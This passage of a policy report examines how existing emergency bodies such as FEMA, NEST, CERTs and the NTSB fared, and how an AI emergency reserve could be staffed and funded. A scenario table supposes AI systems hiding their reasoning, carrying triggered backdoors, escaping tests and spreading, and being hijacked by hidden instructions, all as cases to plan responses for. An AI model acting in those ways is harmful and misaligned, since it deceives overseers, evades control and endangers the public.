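The ranking is only indirectly relevant to a reserve. The experts were judging ways to prevent a catastrophe by changing developers' incentives, and none of the five categories at the top and bottom concerns emergency response. Their scepticism about mandatory audits does not imply scepticism about a duty desk or an emergency fund. Their support for disclosure is more relevant, because responders depend on developers' information. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for looking for dangerous flaws.

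Other panels have been more optimistic. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and the experts considered a broad range of these effective and technically feasible. The two results may not conflict, since an audit requirement can be technically feasible and still have little chance of passing Congress.

The largest panel assessed the risks themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 international experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, also over three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, on current trends. These risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the chance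 of at least one catastrophe could be much lower than the figure of about 85% for 18 independent risks. Anyone who uses these estimates to size a reserve would need to avoid counting the same disaster several times.

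## How existing emergency bodies have performed

Governments already keep standing bodies for hurricanes, nuclear threats, computer break-ins, transport accidents and pandemics. Their records can help planners judge whether a standing body for AI would still have staff when an emergency came, which risk estimates can't show. Auditors have examined several of these bodies, and the records suggest that setting one up is easier than keeping it in working order between emergencies.

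### FEMA and the wait for a declaration

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the US government's response to disasters. It acts at full scale once the President declares an emergency or a major disaster, normally after a governor reports that the event is beyond the state's means. Much of its job is then to coordinate other agencies. It sends them work orders, called mission assignments, and reimburses them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,017 mission assignments for Hurricane Helene in 2024, including debris removal by Army engineers and water testing by the Environmental Protection Agency.

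An AI reserve could copy this arrangement. In the hypothetical emergency at the sign-in supplier, a duty officer could then have ordered CAISSI to lend a specialist and the armed forces to lend spare machines, without first negotiating who would pay.

FEMA's trigger, a presidential declaration, is a worse model because approval can take weeks. Since January 2025, President Trump has taken a month and a half on average to approve a request for a major disaster declaration, according to an Associated Press analysis by Lieb and Wildeman (2026), *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*. The average was about three weeks in his first term and under President Biden, and less than two weeks under the four presidents before Trump. Some approvals are much faster. Trump approved aid two days after the Texas floods of July 2025, for example. The President can also declare an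 emergency before a storm arrives, which releases more limited help.

The President has discretion over the decision, and the article's headline gives approval rates for requests from Republican and Democratic governors. The White House denies that politics plays any part. Even if that is true, a hospital shouldn't have to wonder whether its state's vote will affect the decision. A trigger with a fixed threshold would largely avoid this problem.

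FEMA's system also depends on visible damage, which officials may spend several weeks inspecting before they send a request. The access to Australia's Medicare portal left no visible damage to inspect. An AI body would have to start work with a small team while it only suspected an emergency, and reserve the formal declaration for expensive measures.

FEMA's staff also ran short when Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck less than two weeks apart in 2024. FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, the most in its history, and some were not fully trained for the work. In November only 4% of its incident management workforce, the people who support disaster response in the field, was still available, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). A reserve that sent all its staff to the first victim of an AI attack would face the same shortage if a second victim needed help.

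### Nuclear specialists with a day job

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team, part of the US energy department, searches for nuclear devices, makes them safe and measures radiation after an accident. The government created it in the 1970s, after an extortionist falsely claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. Real deployments are rare. Most members work at the nuclear weapons laboratories and take turns on call.

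One of the team's best-known successes came after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. The team flew in with radiation detectors and helped Canadian searchers find fragments scattered across a huge, frozen area. Its weaknesses are harder to judge because much of its work is secret, but GAO reported in 2006 that two of its main bases had only the lowest level of physical security the department's rules allowed, even though some of the equipment and skills there existed nowhere else.

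The staffing model seems well suited to AI, because a specialist who tests models every day keeps the necessary skills between emergencies. The equipment would not last as long. Radioactive material gives off the same radiation as it did in 1978, so a good detector remains useful for decades, but the hacking skills of AI models changed greatly from one generation to the next in AISI's tests. An AI team would have to replace its tools, and relearn what to look for, several times during one specialist's career.

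Secrecy would also hamper an AI team more than a nuclear search team. A nuclear search team can work without explaining itself to the public, but AI responders would need sixty hospitals to change their keys, and would have to tell them which keys to change and why.

### Computer emergency teams

Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988, weeks after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines. Most countries now have a national team. These teams publish warnings, coordinate repairs and advise victims. A phone call is enough to get their help, which makes them the quickest of the bodies compared here, but they rarely have the power to order anyone to act.

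The WannaCry worm, which locked files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom, exposed this limit in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's own computer security team had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch that would have stopped it. The worm still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on the warnings. It had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested the plan locally, so it was unclear at first who should lead. A private researcher found the worm's off switch, largely by luck.

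An AI desk that could only send warnings would probably have similar results. It would need at least a way to check who had acted on them.

Carnegie Mellon extended the model to AI in 2023 with its AI Security Incident Response Team, which became fully operational that October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team serves defence and national security organisations and combines network engineers, AI practitioners and threat researchers under a leader who can explain technical findings to the people affected. It handles incidents and looks for and tracks weaknesses in AI systems.

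After six months the team's leaders reported that weaknesses in AI are cyber weaknesses and that the established procedures for cyber incidents are a good base. They also found that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong, and that tools for finding the weaknesses weren't good enough yet. One leader expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. Their report supports adding AI specialists to an existing cyber agency, but they were assessing their own team, and no public audit of it appears to exist. In 2024 they were also mostly concerned with attacks on AI systems, and responding to an agent that breaks out of its developer's test may require changing more than 20% of the structure.

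### Two ways to investigate an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends investigators to a serious US transport accident within hours. It can demand evidence but can't order changes, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. A final report usually takes a year or more, but the board can make urgent recommendations earlier. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board took six weeks to recommend closing a helicopter route beside the airport, and the aviation regulator agreed within days.

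The investigators found that the regulator had more than 15,000 records of aircraft passing too close to each other near that airport in about three years and had not acted on them. Near-miss reports about AI agents would be just as useless if nobody had the job of looking for patterns in them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government modelled loosely on the NTSB, began work in 2022 and completed three reviews, according to Greene (2025) in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* Greene has a stake in the board's reputation, since he led the White House team that drafted the order behind it and later served as a member, but he is frank about its faults.

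The board's best work was on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service in 2023. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in, and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all employees to put security ahead of any conflicting priority. But the board couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, and Greene points out that another company might have refused. He recommends giving the board a limited power to demand evidence, with approval from officials outside it.

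He thinks the board's closeness to CISA was perhaps its designers' biggest mistake. In late 2024 the board began a fourth review, of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, while CISA was still helping the victims. Some companies feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board, and were more comfortable talking to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This supports putting responders and investigators in separate offices.

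The review was never finished. Trump dismissed all 15 board members on his first full day in office in January 2025 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and also ended memberships of several other advisory committees. The order that created the board remained in force, but the board still had no members eight months later.

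Two bills from autumn 2026 would replace it. A House bill would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with no regulatory or enforcement authority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. That would repeat the arrangement Greene regrets. Senator Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also accept anonymised reports of near-misses. Markey's version is much closer to the NTSB and looks like the better design.

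The Hugging Face breach would have been an obvious first case. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, as well as rules on which data developers must keep. The rules matter because an AI incident leaves no physical wreckage to examine. Greene sensibly advises against starting a review before responders have contained the incident, but by then a developer may have deleted logs or retrained the model. On the first day, a duty officer could order the developer to preserve the evidence, and the investigators could start later.

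### The pandemic office

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, after the poor early response to Covid-19. The office was meant to advise the President, clarify each agency's role, and run drills. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article by Akash Wasil in Georgetown Security Studies Review, recommended the office as a model for AI, but acknowledged that scientists understand viruses much better than frontier models and that AI threats are more varied. Wasil also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for an AI emergency response unit.

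The White House pandemic preparedness office had about 20 staff at one point and held regular interagency meetings on bird flu until January 2025, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the peak at 15 staff. By mid-2025 the office had no staff. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House appointed a health official to lead it, and a second specialist joined the National Security Council.

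The White House says three of its councils now share the work. Former officials told NOTUS that agencies sometimes can't settle a dispute alone and need somebody to say who is in charge. The office also wrote an outbreak playbook, which went to the National Security Council when the office lost its staff. One former official thought the new administration had retrieved the playbook but didn't know whether anyone was following it.

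A small coordinating office is cheap and close to the President, and the Super Intelligence Force is attractive for the same reasons. But when nearly all the staff leave at once, little remains except documents, and a law that creates an office evidently doesn't guarantee that it will stay staffed.

### A stockpile that ran out

The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines, vaccines and medical equipment for emergencies in which ordinary suppliers can't keep up. Federal health officials decide when to release these supplies, usually after a state asks for them. The stockpile's emergency packages are meant to arrive within 12 hours.

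The US Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. By early April 2020, the stockpile had shipped nearly 12 million more, about 90% of what it had left. Officials had estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion. About 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were unusable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the year before. GAO found in 2022 that the stockpile held most of the types of supplies that government experts recommended, but often not in the recommended amounts, which officials blamed on the budget.

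Medicines, at least, deteriorate slowly. In a federal testing programme, about 88% of the drug batches tested were still good a year or more after their expiry date.

### What an AI stockpile could hold

An AI stockpile could hold reserved computing power, clean offline copies of key software, and defensive models like the one Hugging Face used to read its attack logs. No government appears to have published a list of such items, so the lifetimes below are estimates.

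Computing power would probably last longest. Chips can work for five years or more, and responders don't need the newest ones to analyse logs. The proposed CAISI+ facility would have a few hundred advanced chips at most, which gives a rough idea of scale. The government could own a small cluster for sensitive evidence and pay cloud companies for priority access to more. A contract gives the government access to newer machines without having to buy them, but it is useless if the emergency has disabled that cloud company, so the reserve should have contracts with at least two companies.

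Defensive models would go out of date much faster. At the rate of progress AISI measured, a model stored for a year could face attackers with far more capable agents. An older model may still read logs well, since that is easier than breaking into a network. Staff would have to test this every few months on logs from recent incidents, and expect to replace the model about twice a year. They should keep models from two developers in case one is involved in the attack.

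The reserve should keep several dated copies of software offline and have someone practise installing them, because either an old copy or the newest one may be unsafe. Suppliers often repair security flaws monthly, so a copy from last spring would bring a hospital back online with weaknesses that attackers already know. But in the invented emergency, the agent had altered the latest copy. The hospitals would have to keep their own patient records and settings, because these go out of date daily.

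An inventory would be cheaper than any of these. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted detailed records of which models and agents organisations run and which outside services those depend on, according to ExecutiveGov. The players in RAND's exercise lacked such a list when they tried to decide what to disconnect. The inventory would become unreliable within months unless suppliers had to report changes.

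Most of the budget would go on testing and replacing equipment, as the ventilators show. The government could pay a supplier to do this with equipment the supplier already uses, much as some medical suppliers rotate emergency goods through their ordinary sales.

### Whether an idle body can stay ready

A sceptic might say that standing bodies and funds will decline, because a rarely used body loses its best people and then its budget goes to something more urgent. The stockpile supports this view, and so does a remark by Chris Currie of GAO in Federal News Network's *GAO reviews how FEMA is helping disaster survivors recover* (2026). No large hurricane made landfall in the US in 2025, and Currie thinks this luck "might've lulled us to sleep" about how much FEMA had changed.

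More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and GAO found that the agency made its cuts without analysing whether it could still do its job. In CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026), FEMA's acting head said that a little over 30% of the disaster workforce was ready to deploy, within the normal range of 30 to 40% and well above the 12% available at the start of the 2025 season. That is an improvement, but the same percentage of a smaller workforce is fewer people, so a reserve should publish the number of specialists who could deploy immediately as well as the percentage.

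Some bodies failed even though they were in use. The Cyber Safety Review Board was in the middle of an investigation when it lost its members, and the pandemic office was coordinating the response to bird flu until the change of president. Both were small, close to the previous administration and easy to empty, so more work would not have saved them.

Regular work seems to have helped other bodies stay competent. The NTSB always has accidents to investigate, and between investigations its staff follow up old recommendations, study trends and train people. Computer emergency teams get calls every day. The nuclear team has few emergencies, but its members use related skills in their main jobs. An AI duty desk could handle small control incidents and near-misses all year, which would also give hospitals and developers a reason to keep its phone number.

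Legal protection is useful if it is specific. Congress required a pandemic office but couldn't make a president fill it. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress went further with FEMA and barred the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing the agency's ability to perform its missions. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that a plan to halve FEMA's workforce violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*). By then thousands of employees had already left, and a court can't bring back their experience. GAO suggests that Congress also require a report on FEMA's workforce planning before each hurricane season. A law for an AI reserve could set a minimum number of trained responders. Because AI emergencies have no season, it could also require an unannounced test twice a year,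 with the results sent to Congress.

| Body | Mandate and trigger | Speed | Powers | Record | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Coordinates disaster response after a presidential declaration | Two days in some cases; six weeks on average since 2025 for major disasters | Can assign and pay other agencies | Record deployment in 2024, then 4% of field staff available | Copy the work orders, not the wait for visible damage |
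| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | Finds and assesses nuclear dangers when another agency asks | Built to deploy within hours | Technical help to the agency in charge | Helped find satellite debris in 1978; weak security at key bases in 2006 | Specialists with related day jobs; tools need replacing far more often |
| Computer emergency teams | Warn and advise after a call or report | Hours | Mostly advice | Warnings before WannaCry did not protect at least 80 hospital trusts | A good home for the duty desk, with a way to check compliance |
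| Accident investigators | Find causes after a serious accident or cyber incident | NTSB on site in hours, with final reports after a year or more; cyber reviews took months | NTSB can demand evidence; the cyber board could not | Quick safety change after the 2025 air collision; cyber board dismissed mid-review | An independent office, with evidence preserved from the first day |
| Pandemic office | Advises the President and coordinates agencies at all times | Depends on staffing | Access to the President, no command over agencies | 15 to 20 staff at its peak, none by mid-2025, one official in July 2026 | Useful for settling disputes, too fragile to be the whole reserve |
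| Strategic National Stockpile | Supplies medical goods when ordinary supply fails | 12 hours for emergency packages | Holds and releases goods | Ran short of masks and working ventilators in 2020 | Budget for testing and replacement from the start |

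## Staffing: permanent experts and people on call

Besides equipment, a reserve needs people who understand AI models, and in the US most of those people work outside government. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). They conclude that the federal government usually takes months to bring in outside experts, even for a few days or weeks of work.

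### Seven crises and the skills they need

The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years, all of which would need people who test models and probe them for weaknesses. The table lists the other skills. Model researchers study how a model behaves and how to control it, and multi-agent specialists study how several models influence one another. Engineers monitor computing use and can roll back or shut down a system. Data forensics specialists trace contaminated or leaked data.

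| Crisis | What the AI specialists would do | Skills besides model testing |
|---|---|---|
| A public model works out secret details of US satellite coverage from open sources | Find out what it revealed and check other models | Model research, engineering, data forensics |
| A military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning | Establish whether bad data, an attack or the model itself is to blame | Model research, multi-agent work, engineering, defence against attacks, data forensics |
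| A hostile state triggers a backdoor in an AI system used in critical infrastructure | Find the trigger and design a manual override while services keep running | The same five |
| A US espionage agent escapes from a test and spreads abroad | Learn to recognise copies so that authorities can cut them off | Model research, multi-agent work, engineering |
| Hackers steal and publish a model that is good at biological design | Assess the danger and help other developers protect their models | Defence against attacks |
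| Somebody jailbreaks a model and creates a new pathogen | Trace the models and tools involved and prevent a repeat | Model research, defence against attacks, data forensics, risk governance |
| A drug company's agent designs a poison and recruits people online to put it in a reservoir | Shut down the agent, look for others and advise the police | Model research, multi-agent work |

Six of the seven crises require model research, so a team that can afford only a few specialists should probably start with testers and model researchers. The report's list of skills also includes application security, which covers jailbreaks and instructions hidden in files. None of the seven crises requires it, but a reserve should include it because hidden instructions in a maintenance file appeared to have hijacked the agent in the hypothetical grid emergency.

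O'Brien and colleagues selected crises in which AI specialists would make a substantial difference, so the scenarios can't show that such specialists would be the scarcest people in an emergency. In the invented emergency at the sign-in supplier, one or two specialists might have recognised an AI agent at work, but the hospitals needed dozens of ordinary engineers. A reserve has to plan for both groups, and ordinary engineers are much easier to find.

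### Legal routes into government

O'Brien and colleagues review three hiring routes that avoid the usual competitive procedure, as well as contracts with outside companies.

| Route | How it works | Usual delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A university, non-profit or federally funded research centre lends an employee, and the two sides agree who pays | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes for-profit companies |
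| Expert or consultant appointment | An agency hires a specialist from any employer, who can work only when needed and can waive pay | Could be short, but internal reviews slow it down | The specialist can't do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A | An agency fills a type of job that the federal personnel office has exempted from competitive hiring | Weeks or months | The government pays the whole cost, and the version for critical needs allows at most 60 days a year |
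| Standing contract | An agency signs a contract with several companies and orders specialists' time when it needs them | Several months or more to set up, then weeks for each order | Contractors can't direct federal employees or take the government's decisions |

Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. If an agency had started hiring a specialist on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed its breach, that person would have arrived between mid-October and mid-January.

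Agencies can avoid most of the delay by doing the paperwork in advance. Under what the report calls a "zero-hour" arrangement, the government hires and vets specialists, who stay in their ordinary jobs until it calls them. They can also get their building passes and computer accounts, which normally take a few weeks, before they are called.

An agency can also designate a recruit as a special government employee, a legal status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year. The status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules and lets the person's usual employer keep paying them, which matters a lot to someone on a technology company's salary.

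The report makes six recommendations. Agencies should count the AI security specialists they already have, write emergency clauses into contracts, and train hiring staff to recognise good candidates. Congress or the personnel office should create a hiring route that covers company employees, and security clearances should be faster. The most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps of outsiders the government has already vetted. Its members would train together, perhaps twice a year, and have job protection like that of military reservists. O'Brien and colleagues think only the corps might be enough by itself.

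They leave open which department should run the corps. Researchers at leading AI companies told them they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, because it has a reputation for bureaucracy and they object to some of its work. CISA is part of that department, so putting the duty desk there could make recruitment harder. CAISI could instead recruit and train the reservists, and lend them to CISA's desk in an emergency.

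### Security clearances

Several of the seven crises involve state secrets, so specialists may need a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, partly because investigators interview the candidate's relatives, colleagues and neighbours.

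An interim clearance can save several months, though some agencies restrict it so heavily that it is of little use. Agencies also disagree about how to treat past drug use, and may take weeks or months to accept another agency's clearance. Non-citizens are not eligible, and they earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022, according to a White House figure the report cites.

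O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving reservists security clearances in advance because nobody can predict which crisis will involve secrets. Clearances make sense for an escaped espionage agent, but the logs at Hugging Face were presumably not classified, and those at the invented sign-in supplier wouldn't be either. A reserve could therefore have two lists. A small cleared group would handle military and intelligence cases, and a larger group, open to non-citizens after a shorter background check, could start work on company and hospital systems the same day.

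### How many people a permanent team needs

The simplest way to have experts ready is to employ them. A country that wants five specialists on duty around the clock would need nearly twice the 15 people it takes to fill three shifts of five in a single day.

Staffing five posts around the clock takes 27 people, assuming each works a 40-hour week and spends six weeks a year on holiday or sick leave and four on training and exercises. Each person then covers a post for 42 weeks, or 1,680 hours, a year. Five posts staffed for all 8,760 hours of the year require 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 1,680 gives just over 26. If one in ten positions is vacant, the team needs 30 positions to keep 27 filled. These figures exclude managers and the overlap between shifts when one person briefs the next.

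CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff in November 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Even if all of them had been suitable, there would have been too few to fill the roster, and serving on it would have required them to stop evaluating models.

A cheaper design would keep one specialist awake at the desk and four on call at home. On the same assumptions, staffing the desk around the clock takes six people. Filling the four on-call positions takes another 16 if nobody is on call for more than one week in four. Those 16 can test models during their normal working hours. The nuclear team has a similar arrangement. But the first hour of an emergency would depend on one person, who would need the authority to order reversible steps alone.

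The usual objection to permanent staff is that governments pay less than AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Leading US developers have advertised comparable jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares. In the US government, base pay for an outside expert or consultant could not exceed about $163,000 in 2025.

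O'Brien and colleagues argue that hundreds of permanent specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that AI companies usually have the most current knowledge. The UK institute is a partial counterexample, since it has built a large team on lower pay, probably because it offers interesting work and early access to new models. A quiet duty desk would offer less of both, which is another reason to combine it with testing.

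Keeping such a team is also difficult. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

A government still needs some permanent experts. Federal guidance requires agencies that hire contractors for important work to have enough expertise of their own to evaluate that work and propose alternatives. Without that expertise, officials facing an AI emergency would have to accept whatever the contractor recommended.

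### Volunteers and part-time soldiers

Estonia has used volunteers for this kind of work for more than a decade. In spring 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Specialists from banks, telephone companies and the state worked together informally to keep services running. The government formalised this cooperation in 2011 by setting up a cyber unit in the Defence League, the country's voluntary defence organisation. The unit's members have ordinary jobs, mostly in technology, and train in their spare time.

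The model is inexpensive, and members already know their counterparts at other companies, which can save hours in a crisis. But it depends on the country being small, with many specialists who know one another and take the threat from a neighbour seriously. The unit's public record since 2011 consists mainly of training and exercises, so the best evidence for the model is still the informal response of 2007.

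The US National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers whom state governors can call up, has dealt with more real incidents. In late October 2020, ransomware hit the University of Vermont Medical Center. About a week later, the governor sent the Guard's cyber team to help staff check and clean thousands of computers. The hospital got its electronic patient records back after almost a month. In July 2025, the governor of Minnesota called up Guard specialists four days after the city of Saint Paul discovered an attack on its systems.

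In both cases the Guard was too late to contain the attack but helped with the recovery, which is the help the twenty hospitals in the invented emergency would have needed. It is also legally simple to call up, because a governor can do so without waiting for the federal government. But few of its members are likely to be experts on frontier models. Many also have civilian jobs in technology, so calling up a hundred of them might leave some hospitals and banks without their own security staff when they most need them.

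### Private companies on retainer

The EU pays private companies to be on call. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, manages the EU Cybersecurity Reserve under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025. Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 private providers, which are subject to ownership checks. The European Commission is contributing €36 million over three years to pay for help with significant and large-scale incidents in critical sectors such as health and energy.

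A hospital that needs help from these companies has to go through its national cyber crisis authority or computer emergency team, which sends a request to ENISA for assessment. EU institutions apply through their own emergency team. Some countries outside the EU can also apply, and Ukraine became one of them in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

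GIT Sicherheit (2025) expected the Reserve to be fully operational by the end of 2025. No government appears to have announced using it in a real incident. In June 2026, ENISA's Cyber Europe exercise included the Reserve for the first time. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that participants dealt with simulated attacks on ports and railways and had to follow the procedure for requesting help. The exercise can show whether the forms and contacts work, but it is a weak test of whether 47 companies would have enough engineers free during a real incident.

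Money may be less of a constraint than people. The budget averages €12 million a year, which pays for 8,000 working days, assuming an engineer costs €1,500 a day. Sending forty engineers to the hospitals in the invented emergency for two weeks would use 560 of those days and cost €840,000. The EU could afford that several times a year. But the providers also have private customers, and an attack serious enough to activate the Reserve would probably lead many of them to call for help too. The contracts should therefore guarantee a minimum number of people within a fixed time, with a penalty for failing to send them.

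According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the agency can convert unused response services into preparedness work where the contract allows. This is sensible because governments then needn't waste time they have paid for. In a quiet year, the engineers could visit hospitals and learn how their systems work. This would help counter the decline of idle emergency bodies, at least in skills.

The Reserve would be useful for rebuilding a hospital's computers after an AI agent had damaged them. It would be less suited to working out why the agent did so, unless ENISA also contracts organisations that test frontier models.

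### Two US steps in June 2026

The US took two steps towards its own technical talent pool in June 2026. One was NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 confirms that the memorandum establishes an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of top experts from outside government. The fact sheet does not specify the number of experts, their pay or how they would be called up, and it mentions no role for them outside national security.

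The other step was part of Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order gave the federal personnel office until 1 August to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force. The office launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, many of them early in their careers, for terms of around two years. These recruits are regular staff rather than experts on call, but they could strengthen agencies' everyday work, and some might later join a reserve.

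### When the experts work for the company under investigation

The people who know most about a misbehaving model are usually the ones who built it. Suppose officials doubt a developer's account of how its agent got into a hospital supplier's systems, and the best-qualified reservists all work for that developer. They would also own shares in the company, have friends on the team responsible and expect to return to their jobs there.

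US law largely rules this out. Criminal law bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or an outside employer's. Shares can create a conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even if the employee can't sell them yet. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers, but O'Brien and colleagues expect them to decide case by case, which would be slow during an emergency.

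The report suggests that ethics lawyers prepare "ethical walls" in advance to keep reservists away from particular information or decisions. For example, an engineer from the developer might explain how the model stores its logs but would not see the evidence about who ignored an alarm. Hiring people through a contractor avoids many of the rules that apply to individuals, but the agency still has to make sure that the contractor doesn't use its position to win other work.

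It would often be simpler for the developer's employees to help as representatives of their company than as government staff. They can answer questions, run commands and hand over records, while permanent officials check the answers and make the decisions. The government can then use their knowledge without giving them authority over the investigation. This works only if the permanent officials know enough to notice an evasive answer.

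Employees of a rival developer are also an awkward choice. They may understand similar models well, but they would see a competitor's secrets, and their shares might rise if the competitor did badly. Universities, national laboratories and non-profits would be better places to look first for investigators, although they are not automatically independent either. METR's investigators, for example, accepted free use of OpenAI's models and worked on terms OpenAI had set. A reserve could at least pay for such work itself and set the terms.

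Strict rules can also drive away good people. Federal law permanently bars former federal employees from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers interpret this to mean that a returning researcher can't work on the same matter at the university. A professor might reasonably refuse two weeks of service that would permanently bar them from a research project.

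### Whether reservists would be free to come

An AI emergency may also hit the reservists' employers. If attackers used the same flaw against several developers, each would want to keep its own security staff, and many of them would probably want to stay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a lending institution can end an assignment at any time, though the personnel office advises giving 30 days' notice where possible. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times.

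Job protection would stop an employer from dismissing a reservist who reports for duty. But the employer may need the same person for its own emergency, and taking a developer's best engineers away while its agent is still running could be harmful. The government should therefore recruit reservists from many employers, limit how many it takes from each, and ask the employers to agree to those limits in writing.

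It also needs to list many more people than it wants to deploy. FEMA normally has 30 to 40% of its disaster workforce ready to deploy. Suppose a third of AI reservists have a conflict of interest or can't leave their employer, and 35% of the rest are ready. The government would then need about 86 names to get 20 people. These percentages are guesses for an AI reserve, but the body could replace them with measurements by including reservists in its night-time telephone drills and asking each how soon they could start.

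## Emergency funds and who pays into them

A reserve needs money for reservists, engineers and spare machines, but not all at the same time. It has to pay its permanent staff every month, even when there is no emergency. In an emergency it needs a fairly small sum within hours, to hire engineers and rent computers before anyone knows who is at fault. Victims may later need much larger sums, either as loans to keep them going or as compensation for their losses.

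One fund would probably serve all three needs badly. In a quiet year with a tight budget, officials would be tempted to spend the emergency money on salaries. After a large incident, victims' claims could use up the money for the next response. The needs also justify different standards of proof. A government should be able to send engineers to a hospital without first establishing what caused an outage, but it has good reason to investigate the cause before compensating a bank for a week of lost business.

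### Yearly budgets and supplements

Most emergency bodies get their running costs from the ordinary yearly budget. This lets the legislature check what it is paying for, but the budget can shrink or arrive late. In *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the White House proposed cutting CISA's operating budget from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion and expected its staff to fall from about 3,300 to 2,500. When the request came out in April, CISA's parent department was in a partial shutdown that lasted for weeks, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Essential staff normally work through a US shutdown and are paid afterwards, so an AI duty desk might stay open, but it would have trouble keeping people whom AI companies want to hire.

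A programme can also exist in law without any money. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Congress was renewing the main federal cybersecurity grants for states and cities without providing new funds. It also reports that the federal offices coordinating cybersecurity for education and agriculture each have roughly $250,000 a year, enough for one or two specialists.

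The Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for FEMA's response to hurricanes and floods, receives a yearly budget, plus supplements when disasters are worse than expected. The request for 2027 was $28.4 billion. A presidential declaration releases the money. If the balance runs low before Congress adds more, FEMA stops committing money to long-term rebuilding so that it can still afford rescue and shelter. This protects people in immediate danger but delays rebuilding in towns hit by earlier disasters. FEMA took this step in August 2023 and again in August 2024. Hurricane Helene struck that September, and Congress passed a large supplement in December.

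The fund might not cover an AI emergency. US law defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A failure of hospital computers is none of these, though the President could declare a lesser "emergency". Similarly, disaster aid was not available for the federal health department's response to swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 or Zika in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

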